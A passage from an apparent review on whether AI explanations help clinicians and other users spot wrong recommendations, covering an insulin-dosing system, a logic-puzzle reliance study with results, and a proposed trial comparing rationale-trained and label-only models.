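He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, which makes the result hard to interpret. A clinician who reads a nonsensical explanation and becomes less sure of the recommendation is behaving sensibly, but her score falls. The junior clinicians may have chosen a worse dose because of the false reasons, or they may have lost trust in a good one. Separate results for dose and confidence would show which happened. The test shows that clinicians read the explanations and reacted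 to them, but not what happens when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong dose and could hide the error.

The way He and colleagues improved their real explanations makes that situation more likely. Three specialists reviewed early versions, and engineers turned their objections into constraints on what an explanation could contain. The explanation's ten items then included 80.6% of the factors the experts considered most important, up from 58.6%. But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the network that recommends the doses.

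In one example, a patient's blood glucose had risen after his lunchtime dose was lowered. The original explanation treated this combination as a reason for a lower dose, which makes no medical sense, while the constrained version treated it as a reason for a higher one. The constraint may have corrected a poor estimate of what the network did. But if the network really had responded to the combination in the wrong direction, the constraint hid a fault that a clinician could otherwise have seen. Comparing explanations with medical knowledge, as the expert evaluation did, can't show which of these happened.

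### When readers can check the argument

Explanations have helped people catch errors in at least one setting outside medicine. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve visual puzzles and logic questions with an AI that answered six out of ten questions correctly. They counted how often participants agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often participants rejected its answer and found the correct one when it was wrong.

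| | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who read a written explanation recovered from the fewest errors, though the differences between formats fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate experiment with similar puzzles, people who saw explanations were more confident than those who saw only the AI's answer, but no more accurate.

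On the logic questions, the explanation improved both agreement and recovery, as explanation A does in the invented example. Participants' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests that one of them was copied by mistake. The gain in accuracy is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in recovery is less certain.

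A likely reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. If the explanation misapplies a rule, she can reread the rule. A written description of a pattern of shapes is harder to check against the picture, especially for someone who couldn't see the pattern herself.

Diagnostic claims also vary in how easy they are to check. A pathologist can check that a tumour is positive for TTF-1 by reading one line of the report, but judging whether a late recurrence is the more probable explanation takes knowledge that isn't in the report. CORA's citations fell somewhere in between. Physicians could see the cited passage with the relevant sentences highlighted, but they still had to judge whether it settled the question or was only about the same disease. Cohen and colleagues also found that over half of the AI's errors went uncorrected even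 with the best explanations, so people can still miss errors in arguments they are able to check.

### Rationale-trained models and routine care

None of these experiments compares clinicians using a rationale-trained model with clinicians using one trained only on labels. The melanoma experiments came closest, because their model had learned from dermatologists' annotations. But clinicians saw the same model with and without its explanations, so the results don't show whether training on those annotations made the explanations better at revealing errors.

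A trial could test this with two equally accurate models trained on the same patients, one with clinicians' rationales and one with labels alone. A separate component would write the label-only model's explanations. Clinicians would see right and wrong diagnoses from one of the models, with or without the explanation. Comparing the models without explanations would show whether one model's errors are easier to spot. Comparing them with explanations would show whether training on rationales makes clinicians more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. If the two models made errors on different patients, researchers would also have to account for how hard those patients were to diagnose, a problem that complicated the comparison between Spitzer and colleagues' groups.

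The experiments also took place outside routine care, with written cases, exam questions or old records. Clinicians at work have less time for each patient and their wrong decisions have consequences, but they can order another test or ask a colleague. The imaging review's eight most reliable studies include prospective deployments, so some researchers have observed image explanations in use.

He and colleagues' insulin system has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022, but their experiment with clinicians used recorded cases. The system displays the recommended dose first, and clinicians have to click to see the explanation. A log of those clicks could show how often clinicians read explanations, and whether they do so mainly when they already doubt the dose. To measure over-reliance, the hospital would also have to record what the clinician intended to do before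 seeing the advice, what she did afterwards, and later evidence of which decision was right.
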